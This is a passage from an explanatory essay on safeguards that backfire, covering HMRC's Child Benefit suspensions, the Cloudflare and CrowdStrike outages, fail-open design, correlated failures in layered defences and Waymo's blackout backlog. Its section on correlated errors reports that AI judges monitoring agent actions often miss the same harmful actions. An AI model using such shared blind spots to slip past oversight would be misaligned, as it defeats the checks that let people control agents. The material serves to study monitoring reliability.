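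For the full rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office search also now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened a case, and by October it had opened 23,794. By April 2026 the results were:

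| Outcome | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the late PAYE check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Found ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Undecided | 628 | 3% |

HMRC had therefore stopped payments to 14,156 families, or 59%, that it later cleared. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gives 71%, but that is the share whose payments had resumed by the end of December. If both counts are right, HMRC resumed payments to some families it later judged ineligible.

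The 59% is uncertain too. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some of the 9,010 may be eligible families who never answered, much as in Michigan. But once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in Britain, and this probably cleared some people who didn't live there.

Removing the PAYE check explains only some of the mistakes, although the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) attributed them to it in a parliamentary answer, *Child Benefit*. The late PAYE check cleared 5,327 families, and the pilot's version might have cleared fewer, because HMRC says it was stricter. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments even if HMRC had kept the check. Most of the wrongful suspensions happened because HMRC stopped the money before asking any questions.

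HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff made every decision to suspend, not an automated system. But without the PAYE check, staff had little evidence in each case except the flag.

More claimants called in October, and journalists and members of Parliament raised the problem. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of the month, ran the PAYE check on those already open, apologised, and gave people more time to reply. It had completed 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. James Willis, an engineer from Devon who lost his payments after a trip to his sister's funeral in Ireland, was told that reinstatement could take up to ten weeks after HMRC received his documents, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

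### Which remedies work

Fraud and error also cause large losses. HMRC estimates that they cost £270 million in Child Benefit in 2024–25, about 2% of spending, and that this rollout saved £60 million despite its faults. Any extra step before a penalty gives an ineligible person more time to collect money. Whether that step is worth taking depends on how fast the agency loses money and whether it can get it back.

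For Child Benefit, giving notice first costs little. The 60 million pounds comes from about 9,500 ineligible claims, an average of roughly 6,300 pounds each. One more month of payments to a family with two children costs about 195 pounds, or 3% of that average, and HMRC can try to reclaim it. Since March 2026 HMRC has given people a month to reply before it suspends anything. It has also put the PAYE check back at the start, added ferry and rail data, and halved the number of documents it asks for. The National Audit Office supports this more careful approach, but its report gives no error rate for the new process, so there is no direct evidence yet of how many mistakes it prevents.

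The same one-month notice would have been a bad idea for new claims in Michigan in April 2020. A letter does nothing to deter an imposter using someone else's name, and a month is long enough to take the money and disappear. Notice works best for known people who have been receiving payments for years. Holding the money first makes more sense for a new claim from someone whose identity nobody has checked.

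Such a hold can be short or partial. Holding first payments until Fraud Manager had processed the claims might have stopped much of Michigan's imposter fraud, with a small delay for honest applicants, if the program's flags were accurate and staff were available to check them. A bank could hold one suspicious transfer and leave the rest of the account open. If a customer with $2,000 tries to send $1,500 to a stranger, holding the transfer protects most of the money, while freezing the account also stops the customer from buying food. Freezing everything makes more sense if a thief seems to have the password. Neither the Michigan case nor the HMRC case properly tests partial holds, so the argument for them rests on reasoning like this.

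Michigan law now requires a person to confirm fraud findings (Associated Press, 2017). The evidence suggests that human confirmation helps only if the person has information that the automated system lacked and is free to disagree with it. Michigan's investigators had the same logic trees as the computer, and the agency later reversed 44% of their cases. HMRC's PAYE check, by contrast, used separate data, and even a simplified version run by newly trained staff cleared more than a fifth of the families.

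Compensation comes too late to prevent harm, and few people receive it. Michigan's courts approved a settlement of 20 million dollars for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after MiDAS stopped making automatic findings. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of 3,200 pounds, about 63 pounds each. That total is a poor measure of the harm done, because people had to show financial loss or distress to be paid, and fewer than one in 250 of the families whose payments HMRC wrongly suspended received compensation. HMRC still cites it, along with the low number of complaints, when describing claimants' experience.

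An automatic payment of 50 pounds to every wrongly suspended family would have cost about 700,000 pounds, just over 1% of the rollout's estimated savings. HMRC would then have had to pay for wrong flags, whereas in Michigan they brought in revenue. If the payment had grown with each week of delay, HMRC would also have had to track how long families waited. When the National Audit Office asked for the average time to reinstate payments, HMRC couldn't provide it.

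## Security software that takes down what it protects

The safeguards described so far did harm by flagging the wrong people, payments or posts, but security software can also do harm by crashing. A filter can block attacks on a website only if the site's traffic passes through it, so when the filter stops, the traffic may stop too. Antivirus programs often run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Security companies send out frequent updates, often to every customer at once, because attackers keep changing their methods. A mistake in an update can reach millions of machines before anyone notices it.

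### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that stand between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and delivering pages faster. The company estimates that roughly 20% of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). On November 18, 2025, many of those sites began showing error pages. The cause was Bot Management, a machine-learning system that scores how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person.

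The model weighs a list of properties of each request, called features. Cloudflare sends a file with this list to all its servers every five minutes. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The query that builds the list looked up the columns of a table without specifying which database to use. The permissions change gave the query access to a second, underlying copy of the table, so it returned duplicate rows.

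The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the longer list went over the limit. Nobody had written code to handle that error, so the software crashed. The number of features must have more than tripled to exceed 200, although Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that the file had doubled in size. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, also puts the count at more than 200.

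The failure was hard to diagnose because it came and went. The query ran every five minutes while engineers were gradually updating the database cluster, and it produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. According to ThousandEyes, the same site could work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45. A bad update doesn't normally repair itself, and Cloudflare's staff first suspected a huge attack. This seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time. The network mostly recovered at 14:30, after staff stopped the automatic updates and sent out an older file.

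Cloudflare's debugging tools slowed down the traffic that was still getting through. The tools automatically attach extra information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that this used a lot of processing power.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one. When the failure occurred, the new proxy returned error pages, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score means the request probably came from a bot. Suppose a shop on the old proxy had a rule that blocked every request scoring below 30, and 900 of its next 1,000 visitors were people. The rule would have blocked all 900. A shop on the old proxy without such a rule would have noticed nothing.

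The zeros were harder for engineers to recognize as a fault than the error pages, because a wrongly blocked visitor looks like normal filtering. The old proxy should have recorded a missing score as missing, not as zero, so that each customer could set a rule for that case.

### A hurried change in December

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage while protecting its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and TechInformed reports that it had the maximum severity rating of 10.0. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which uses rules to block malicious requests, could inspect only the first 128 kilobytes of a request. Engineers started raising this limit to one megabyte so that attackers couldn't hide malicious content beyond the first 128 kilobytes.

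They released that change gradually. But an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size, so they made a second change to turn the tool off. According to Cloudflare (2025) in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, this one went through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They turned off the tool with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. Staff had used it several times before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The kill switch skipped the rule correctly, but because of a bug that had been there for years, the next piece of code looked for the skipped rule's results and crashed.

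Sites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. This time the old proxy crashed, and the new one was unaffected.

The threat from attackers was a good reason to hurry with the larger inspection limit, but not with the testing tool, which had no effect on customers. Cloudflare says staff followed the standard procedure for the kill switch, so they don't seem to have skipped steps. That procedure sent a seemingly harmless change to every server at once. The company had promised after November to stop single updates from doing this kind of damage, but it hadn't finished the work.

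### CrowdStrike's missing value

The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger failure on July 19, 2024. Its Falcon software monitors the computers of businesses, hospitals and governments for attacks. Falcon includes machine-learning models, but the crash came from a separate part that uses rules written by engineers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to February, when the company added a new type of rule for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 fields to check, but the code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every earlier rule of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. On July 19 a new rule had a specific pattern there. When Falcon looked for the 21st value, it read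 past the end of the list into memory it wasn't allowed to access and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type and used it in four earlier releases without trouble. But those tests and releases all used the wildcard in the last field, so they didn't show that the field worked. The program that checked each new rule before release also wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it missed the error. CrowdStrike didn't release such rules in stages.

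CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update to its Falcon security software after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of them couldn't download the correction because Falcon starts early and crashed them again at each restart. Someone had to delete the faulty file by hand on each of these computers, sometimes after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk.

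CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29. These shares include computers that never crashed. For example, if a quarter of the installations had crashed, 3% offline would mean 12% of the crashed ones were still down after five days. The number online varies by about one percentage point from week to week, so the July 29 figure is close to normal.

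The damage to hospitals is unusually well documented. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) report disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, based on scans of internet-connected systems that they had been collecting to detect ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring systems and the portals where staff look up patients' records. One of the two scanning methods found 128 failures on the day of the outage, against an average of six a day in the previous two weeks, so few of those failures can be coincidence. The scans can't show whether any patient was harmed.

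Falcon's narrow aim is to prevent break-ins, so the outage itself was mostly collateral harm. But criminals exploited it. CrowdStrike's hub lists warnings about a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update, both of which installed software that steals information. Any resulting break-ins were harm of the kind Falcon is meant to prevent, though the hub doesn't include a count of them.

Hospitals also buy security software to avoid losing their systems to attackers, so the July 2024 outage can be roughly compared with the attacks the software is meant to prevent. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average of more than 24 days of disruption when a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its usual systems. Tully and colleagues measured a median downtime of 5.1 hours in July 2024, but about 8% of hospital services were out for more than two days, so the average was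 higher. If the average was a full day, the 759 hospitals lost 759 days in total, about the same as in 32 successful attacks. Falcon could well have prevented that many attacks over several years. However, 759 hospitals losing a day at the same time is probably worse than 32 hospitals losing 24 days each at different times, because patients can't go to the next hospital if that one is down too.

### Failing open or failing closed

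Cloudflare's new proxy failed closed in November, when it could have failed open and let traffic through without scores. As with the bank vault and the fire exit, the better choice depends on what the safeguard protects. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gets through while the safeguard is down, *L* the damage the attacker would do, and *D* the harm from blocking everyone during that time. Failing open is better if

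*p* × *L* < *D*

Suppose a hospital's software for spotting suspicious logins breaks for two hours. If it fails open, staff can still log in with their passwords, but nothing checks whether a password has been stolen. If an intruder has a 1% chance of getting in and doing $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $10,000. If the software fails closed, 1,000 doctors and nurses can't open patients' records. If each delay does $100 of harm on average, the total is $100,000, so the software should fail open.

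Suppose a bank's fraud check on transfers breaks for two hours, during which customers make 1,000 honest transfers and thieves attempt five, worth 4,000 dollars each. If the check fails open and lets every transfer through, the thieves take 20,000 dollars. If it fails closed and holds every transfer, the honest ones are delayed. If the annoyance of each delay costs a customer the equivalent of one dollar, the total is only 1,000 dollars, so the bank should hold the transfers.

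Both answers can change. If an attacker can deliberately break the hospital's check, and would do so if it were set to fail open, *p* is no longer 1%. Above 10%, the hospital should fail closed. If the bank's repair takes so long that customers pay an average of 30 dollars each in late fees, holding the transfers costs more than the fraud. Both also have options between failing open and failing closed. The hospital could admit staff but record every login and prevent anyone from copying thousands of records, and the bank could let through small payments to people the customer has paid before.

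A component that fails closed can also lead people to remove much more protection than the component provided. During the November outage, some of Cloudflare's customers restored their sites by sending visitors straight to their own servers, which removed all of Cloudflare's filtering. If the component had failed open, they would have lost only the bot scores. ThousandEyes saw these moves begin around 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, and some customers stayed away for a day or more after the repair. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours, and that attackers watching a site could have seen the change and launched new attacks. One company Turner was working with had a huge increase in log entries and couldn't yet tell how many were malicious. Failing closed would have made things worse for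 any site that was successfully attacked because it had left Cloudflare, but Turner didn't describe a confirmed case.

Many other customers couldn't leave because logging in to Cloudflare's control panel requires passing Turnstile, the company's bot test, which was also down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan from that December, adds that in both outages the company's security systems kept its own staff from reaching tools they needed. Those access controls also failed closed and lengthened the outage.

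### How much speed is worth

Security companies have a serious objection to slower updates, because attackers don't wait. CrowdStrike argues that it has to respond as fast as attacks happen, and it can do this by changing its software's rules without replacing the whole program. A company that takes a week to test protection against a flaw like the one in React leaves its customers exposed for that week.

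Staged release is much faster than that. The company updates a small share of machines, watches for trouble, and then continues to the rest. Here is an invented schedule:

| Minutes after release | Share of machines updated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 100% |

Protection reaches the average machine after a delay of about 43 minutes. If the company notices a crash within the first ten minutes, a mistake like CrowdStrike's would hit 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

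Whether staging is worth the delay depends on how often updates are faulty and how fast attacks spread. Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash every machine that gets it. For 8.5 million machines, staging then prevents about 840 crashes per update on average. Suppose also that each update blocks an attack that is already breaking into 85 unprotected machines an hour. The delay then allows about 61 more break-ins, so staging is worthwhile unless a break-in is more than about 14 times as bad as a crash, which it might well be. But if only one update in twenty blocks an attack already under way, the average falls to about three break-ins per update, and a break-in would have to be more than about 280 times as bad as a crash to outweigh the benefit of staging. A company could sensibly stage the few urgent updates faster than the rest.

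None of the three faulty changes was urgent in this sense. CrowdStrike's rule was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. In November, Cloudflare's servers could have used a slightly older list of features with little harm, and in December the internal testing tool could have stayed on for another hour. Cloudflare concedes in its plan that near-instant changes across the whole network are useful but "rarely necessary".

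The December outage shows how much time staging needs. The change reached every server within a minute, and automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident two minutes later. If only 1% of servers had received it first, about 0.3% of traffic would have been failing when the alerts came. A failure that small is easier to miss, so the monitoring has to compare updated servers with the others. Staging catches only problems that show up quickly, so it will probably catch an update that crashes computers at the first stage, but an update that quietly prevents Falcon from detecting a certain attack could pass every stage.

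### Old files and kill switches

Another protection is to keep the last file that worked. If a new one is unreadable or too long, the software continues with the old one and raises an alarm. Cloudflare estimated that if it had done this in November, it would have lost at most the latest fine-tuning of its bot detection. A five-minute-old file is nearly as good as a new one, but a month-old file may lack the attacks that matter most, so somebody has to notice the alarm. Keeping the old file also doesn't help if the new one looks valid but is wrong, because the software will accept it.

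The software on a crashed computer can't revert to the old file unless something detects the crashes. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a feature added to detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to a safe mode.

Kill switches have to work fast, so companies can't roll out their effects gradually. Switching back to yesterday's settings is fairly safe because the system has already run on them, but Cloudflare's switch in December put the system into a state it had never been in. Companies can reduce this risk by trying every kind of switch on a few servers before they need it. Turning off a firewall during a wave of attacks could also expose every customer until someone turns it back on, whereas turning off a test rule exposes nobody. And a switch can't help a machine that no longer responds, as CrowdStrike found when it withdrew its faulty update after 78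 minutes.

### What the companies have fixed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, and began testing each field with a value other than a wildcard. It now releases rules in stages. Customers can choose different schedules for test machines and critical systems, or lock a computer to a particular version of the rules, which keeps out later updates whether they are faulty or useful.

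Falcon still runs partly in the kernel. CrowdStrike argues that attackers operate there, so defenders must too. RCPmag (2025) reports that Microsoft planned to give security companies a private preview in July 2025 of a platform for running their products outside the kernel, like ordinary apps. A crash outside the kernel would usually leave the computer running and able to download a fix. But Microsoft's David Weston told CRN that safe release practices, including updates in stages, are "the most important thing you can do" wherever the software runs. Moving out of the kernel wouldn't have helped Cloudflare, whose problem was that it sits in the path of the traffic.

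Cloudflare finished its repair programme in spring 2026. The company's *Code Orange* (2026) says that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages and are automatically reversed if something breaks. If a new file is unusable, the software uses the last good one. If there is none, each product fails open or closed as decided in advance, and Bot Management fails open. Staff have backup access to 18 essential services, and more than 200 employees took part in an emergency drill in April. The company says this work would have avoided both outages. That is believable because it knows their causes in detail, but it is weaker evidence that the work will prevent the next outage.

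The programme itself contributed to an outage on February 20, 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and a change to how it manages these addresses withdrew some of them from the internet. Cyber Security News reports that the outage lasted just over six hours and affected a quarter of the address blocks customers had brought. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the faulty change was meant to automate a manual task, as part of the effort to make all changes safer. The manual process was probably slower and more error-prone in ordinary use, but a person removing one customer's addresses at a time would have had trouble accidentally removing a quarter of all customers' blocks.

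Cloudflare has also argued that the design of the systems around a flaw matters more than how fast anyone patches it. If a second defence limits what an attacker can do, an hour's delay in updating the first does less harm. Customers under attack still want their own rules to take effect immediately, and Cloudflare treats it as a fault when they don't. On November 25, 2026, it logged an incident because some customers' firewall rule changes were slow to reach its network, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident on Nov 25, 2026* (2026), which lists the impact as minor. Nothing in that entry links the delay to staged release, but an affected customer trying to block an attacker would have had to wait while the attack continued.

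## Why several safeguards can fail at the same time

A second defence helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose one filter misses 10% of harmful posts, and a second filter checks everything the first lets through and also misses 10%. Of 1,000 harmful posts, the first misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those, so 1% get past both. Engineers call this defence in depth, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). In that paper's example, several techniques for keeping AI safe each fail 1% of the time, and the chance that they all fail together is one in ten billion. Five techniques would give that figure.

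Both calculations multiply the failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a post that got past the first filter is no more likely than any other harmful post to get past the second. But posts may get past the first filter because they use slang that neither filter recognises, and then the second may miss most of the 100.

### The joint miss rate

The correlation between two filters' misses, written ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same posts. If each filter has a miss rate of *p*,

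ρ = (P(both miss) − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²)

The top line is the excess of joint misses over what independence predicts. The bottom line is the largest excess possible, because both filters can't miss a post more often than one of them does. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this is 1% plus half of 9%, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
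|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint misses of the weaker filters and multiplies those of the better ones by eleven. A slight dependence therefore increases joint failures by a larger factor when the layers are good. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of a particle accelerator, likewise finds that even a small common cause can account for most of the chance that every barrier fails.

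False alarms, by contrast, increase as filters are added. If any filter can block a post and each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, two independent filters block 9.75% of harmless posts, and ten block about 40%. For any number of independent layers, the combined rate is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *f*), where *f* is each layer's false-positive rate. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) applies this formula to layers of intrusion detectors. If the two filters' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, they often block the same harmless posts, and the total falls from 9.75% to about 7.4%. A company could instead require both filters to agree before blocking a post. That would reduce false alarms, but a miss by either filter would let a harmful post through.

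### Where the correlation comes from

The simplest cause is a shared component. If two filters each fail independently in one hour out of 1,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. If both also depend on a login service that is down one hour in 10,000, they will fail together about a hundred times more often. CrowdStrike's faulty update and Cloudflare's oversized file caused damage this way because so many organisations relied on the same software.

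Filters can also share training data or a base model, the general-purpose model that engineers adapt for a particular job. If a shared dataset has few labelled examples in a certain dialect, every filter trained on it will handle that dialect badly, whichever company sells the filter.

Two filters can miss the same posts even when they have nothing in common, because some posts are hard for any filter to catch. Suppose 90% of harmful posts are easy, and each filter misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard, and each filter misses 55%. Each filter then misses 10% overall. If the misses are independent within each group, both filters miss 0.25% of the easy posts and about 30% of the hard ones, or 3.25% of all harmful posts. That is over three times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

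Lastly, even safeguards that make no mistakes can fail together if they share a fallback, such as human reviewers. When YouTube lost most of its reviewers in 2020, it lost them for every kind of video at once. A surge in requests can have the same effect even when the team is fully staffed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Programmers tried to use independence to make software more reliable long before there were AI filters. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has recently revived interest in the idea.

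In the classic test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

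Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, with the middle point at an angle of 180 degrees or an end point at an angle of zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent this, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

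An imperfect second layer can still be useful. In the same data, an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. Adding the second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50, although the factor would have been nearly 2,000 if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, because theirs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and they tested only one problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli raise a harder problem for the supporters in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that nobody can confirm independence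 by testing when the promised failure rate is tiny. If two programs should fail together once in a billion runs, a million tests will almost certainly show no joint failures, and would probably show none even if the true rate were a hundred times higher.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Language models can make the same mistakes even when they come from rival companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers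 accounted for company and architecture, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Each safeguard gives only a yes-or-no answer, so the key measure is how often two of them are wrong on the same case. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for systems that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, and can stop it. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, the joint figure would have been 1.1%. By the formula above, that is a correlation of about 0.43. A layer of fixed rules missed more on its own, 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts. That figure rests on only seven joint misses, and no attacker was adapting to the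 checks, so it would be rash to assume full independence. Still, the two judges had far more joint misses, 29, than the judge and the fixed rules.

More judges add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated ones are worth is

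effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies barely reduced the correlation, which averaged about 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

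Some of these shared errors may be defensible, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the judges' errors were still correlated on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On those items, the nine judges were worth about 2.7 independent votes. Models share errors on other tasks too. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared pairs of models on one set of texts they had to classify. On average, both models misclassified 52% of the texts that at least one of them misclassified, against about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

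Correlated errors also concentrate false alarms on fewer people, who are then wrongly refused everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that used language models to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 companies chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job.

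### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a person at a remote centre to confirm it is safe to proceed. This request guards against a wrong decision by the car. Waymo explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the car waits until someone answers, so the safeguard fails closed.

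Waymo's system for handling its cars' requests for help normally works because different cars need help at different times. During the blackout, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they all met the same unusual condition. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The early hours went well, but a Waymo director told city supervisors that the trouble grew as the outage lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

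City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's second backup, a telephone line for firefighters and police who need a car moved, according to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state regulator of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo said its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), which is consistent with the city's count.

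Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right. Each car's request was reasonable, and a two-minute wait by one car would hardly matter, but hundreds of cars waiting at once blocked streets, and some stalled cars blocked other Waymo cars. According to a post for Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, remote helpers may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately, because one car may have to move before another can.

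If the request is meant to prevent crashes at intersections, the blocked fire engines were collateral harm. If it is meant to protect public safety in general, the blocked engines count directly against it, and judging whether the safeguard backfired that night would require knowing how many crashes the requests prevented.

### Why waiting times rise so suddenly

A queue can go from comfortable to hopeless with a fairly small increase in demand. Take one remote operator who needs a minute per request on average, and can therefore handle 60 an hour. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard queueing formula for the average time from request to answer, in minutes, is

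60 / (60 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes |

Two extra requests an hour barely change the waiting time when an operator already gets 30, but they triple it when the operator already gets 57. Requests come in clusters, and the operator works through each cluster during the next quiet spell. An operator near full capacity has hardly any quiet spells, and can't use idle time from earlier in the day to clear a later cluster.

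These are long-run averages, which don't exist above 60 requests an hour because the queue keeps growing. At 90 an hour, the operator falls behind by 30 requests every hour. After three hours, 90 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait an hour and a half. Even if requests then drop back to 30 an hour, the backlog takes another three hours to clear. Fifty operators sharing one queue would cope better near full capacity, since one is usually about to finish, but they too fall behind once requests exceed what they can handle.

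Waymo says that it set up its confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. Under the same rule, hundreds of cars send far more requests than a few dozen, so the requests can exceed what the staff can answer even if neither the rule nor the staffing changes. The company has since given its cars information about outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in conditions the cars rarely meet. Another option would be for each car to ask as before, then pull over somewhere harmless if nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds. The regulator's staff later asked Waymo for its procedures on rider safety during operational disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

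### Sagan's case against adding more

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His reasons apply to backup systems in general: an extra part can cause a failure that spreads to all the others, people neglect a task they think someone else is doing, and people who feel safer take more risks.

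His example of a spreading failure is an aeroplane with more engines than it needs. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his assumption that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy all the other engines. Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights, a deliberately high figure. A plane that can fly on any one engine would then crash on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three, so adding a third engine makes it less safe than having only one. This part of the argument holds only if the extra layer can damage the others. Security software that a website's traffic passes through can do that. A filter that only adds flags to a reviewer's list can't do so directly, though it can still take up the reviewer's time.

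Neglected duty is harder to assess. Sagan's model starts with a guard who is 75% effective and takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on that choice. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the chance that at least one guard does the job looks quite different:

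| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

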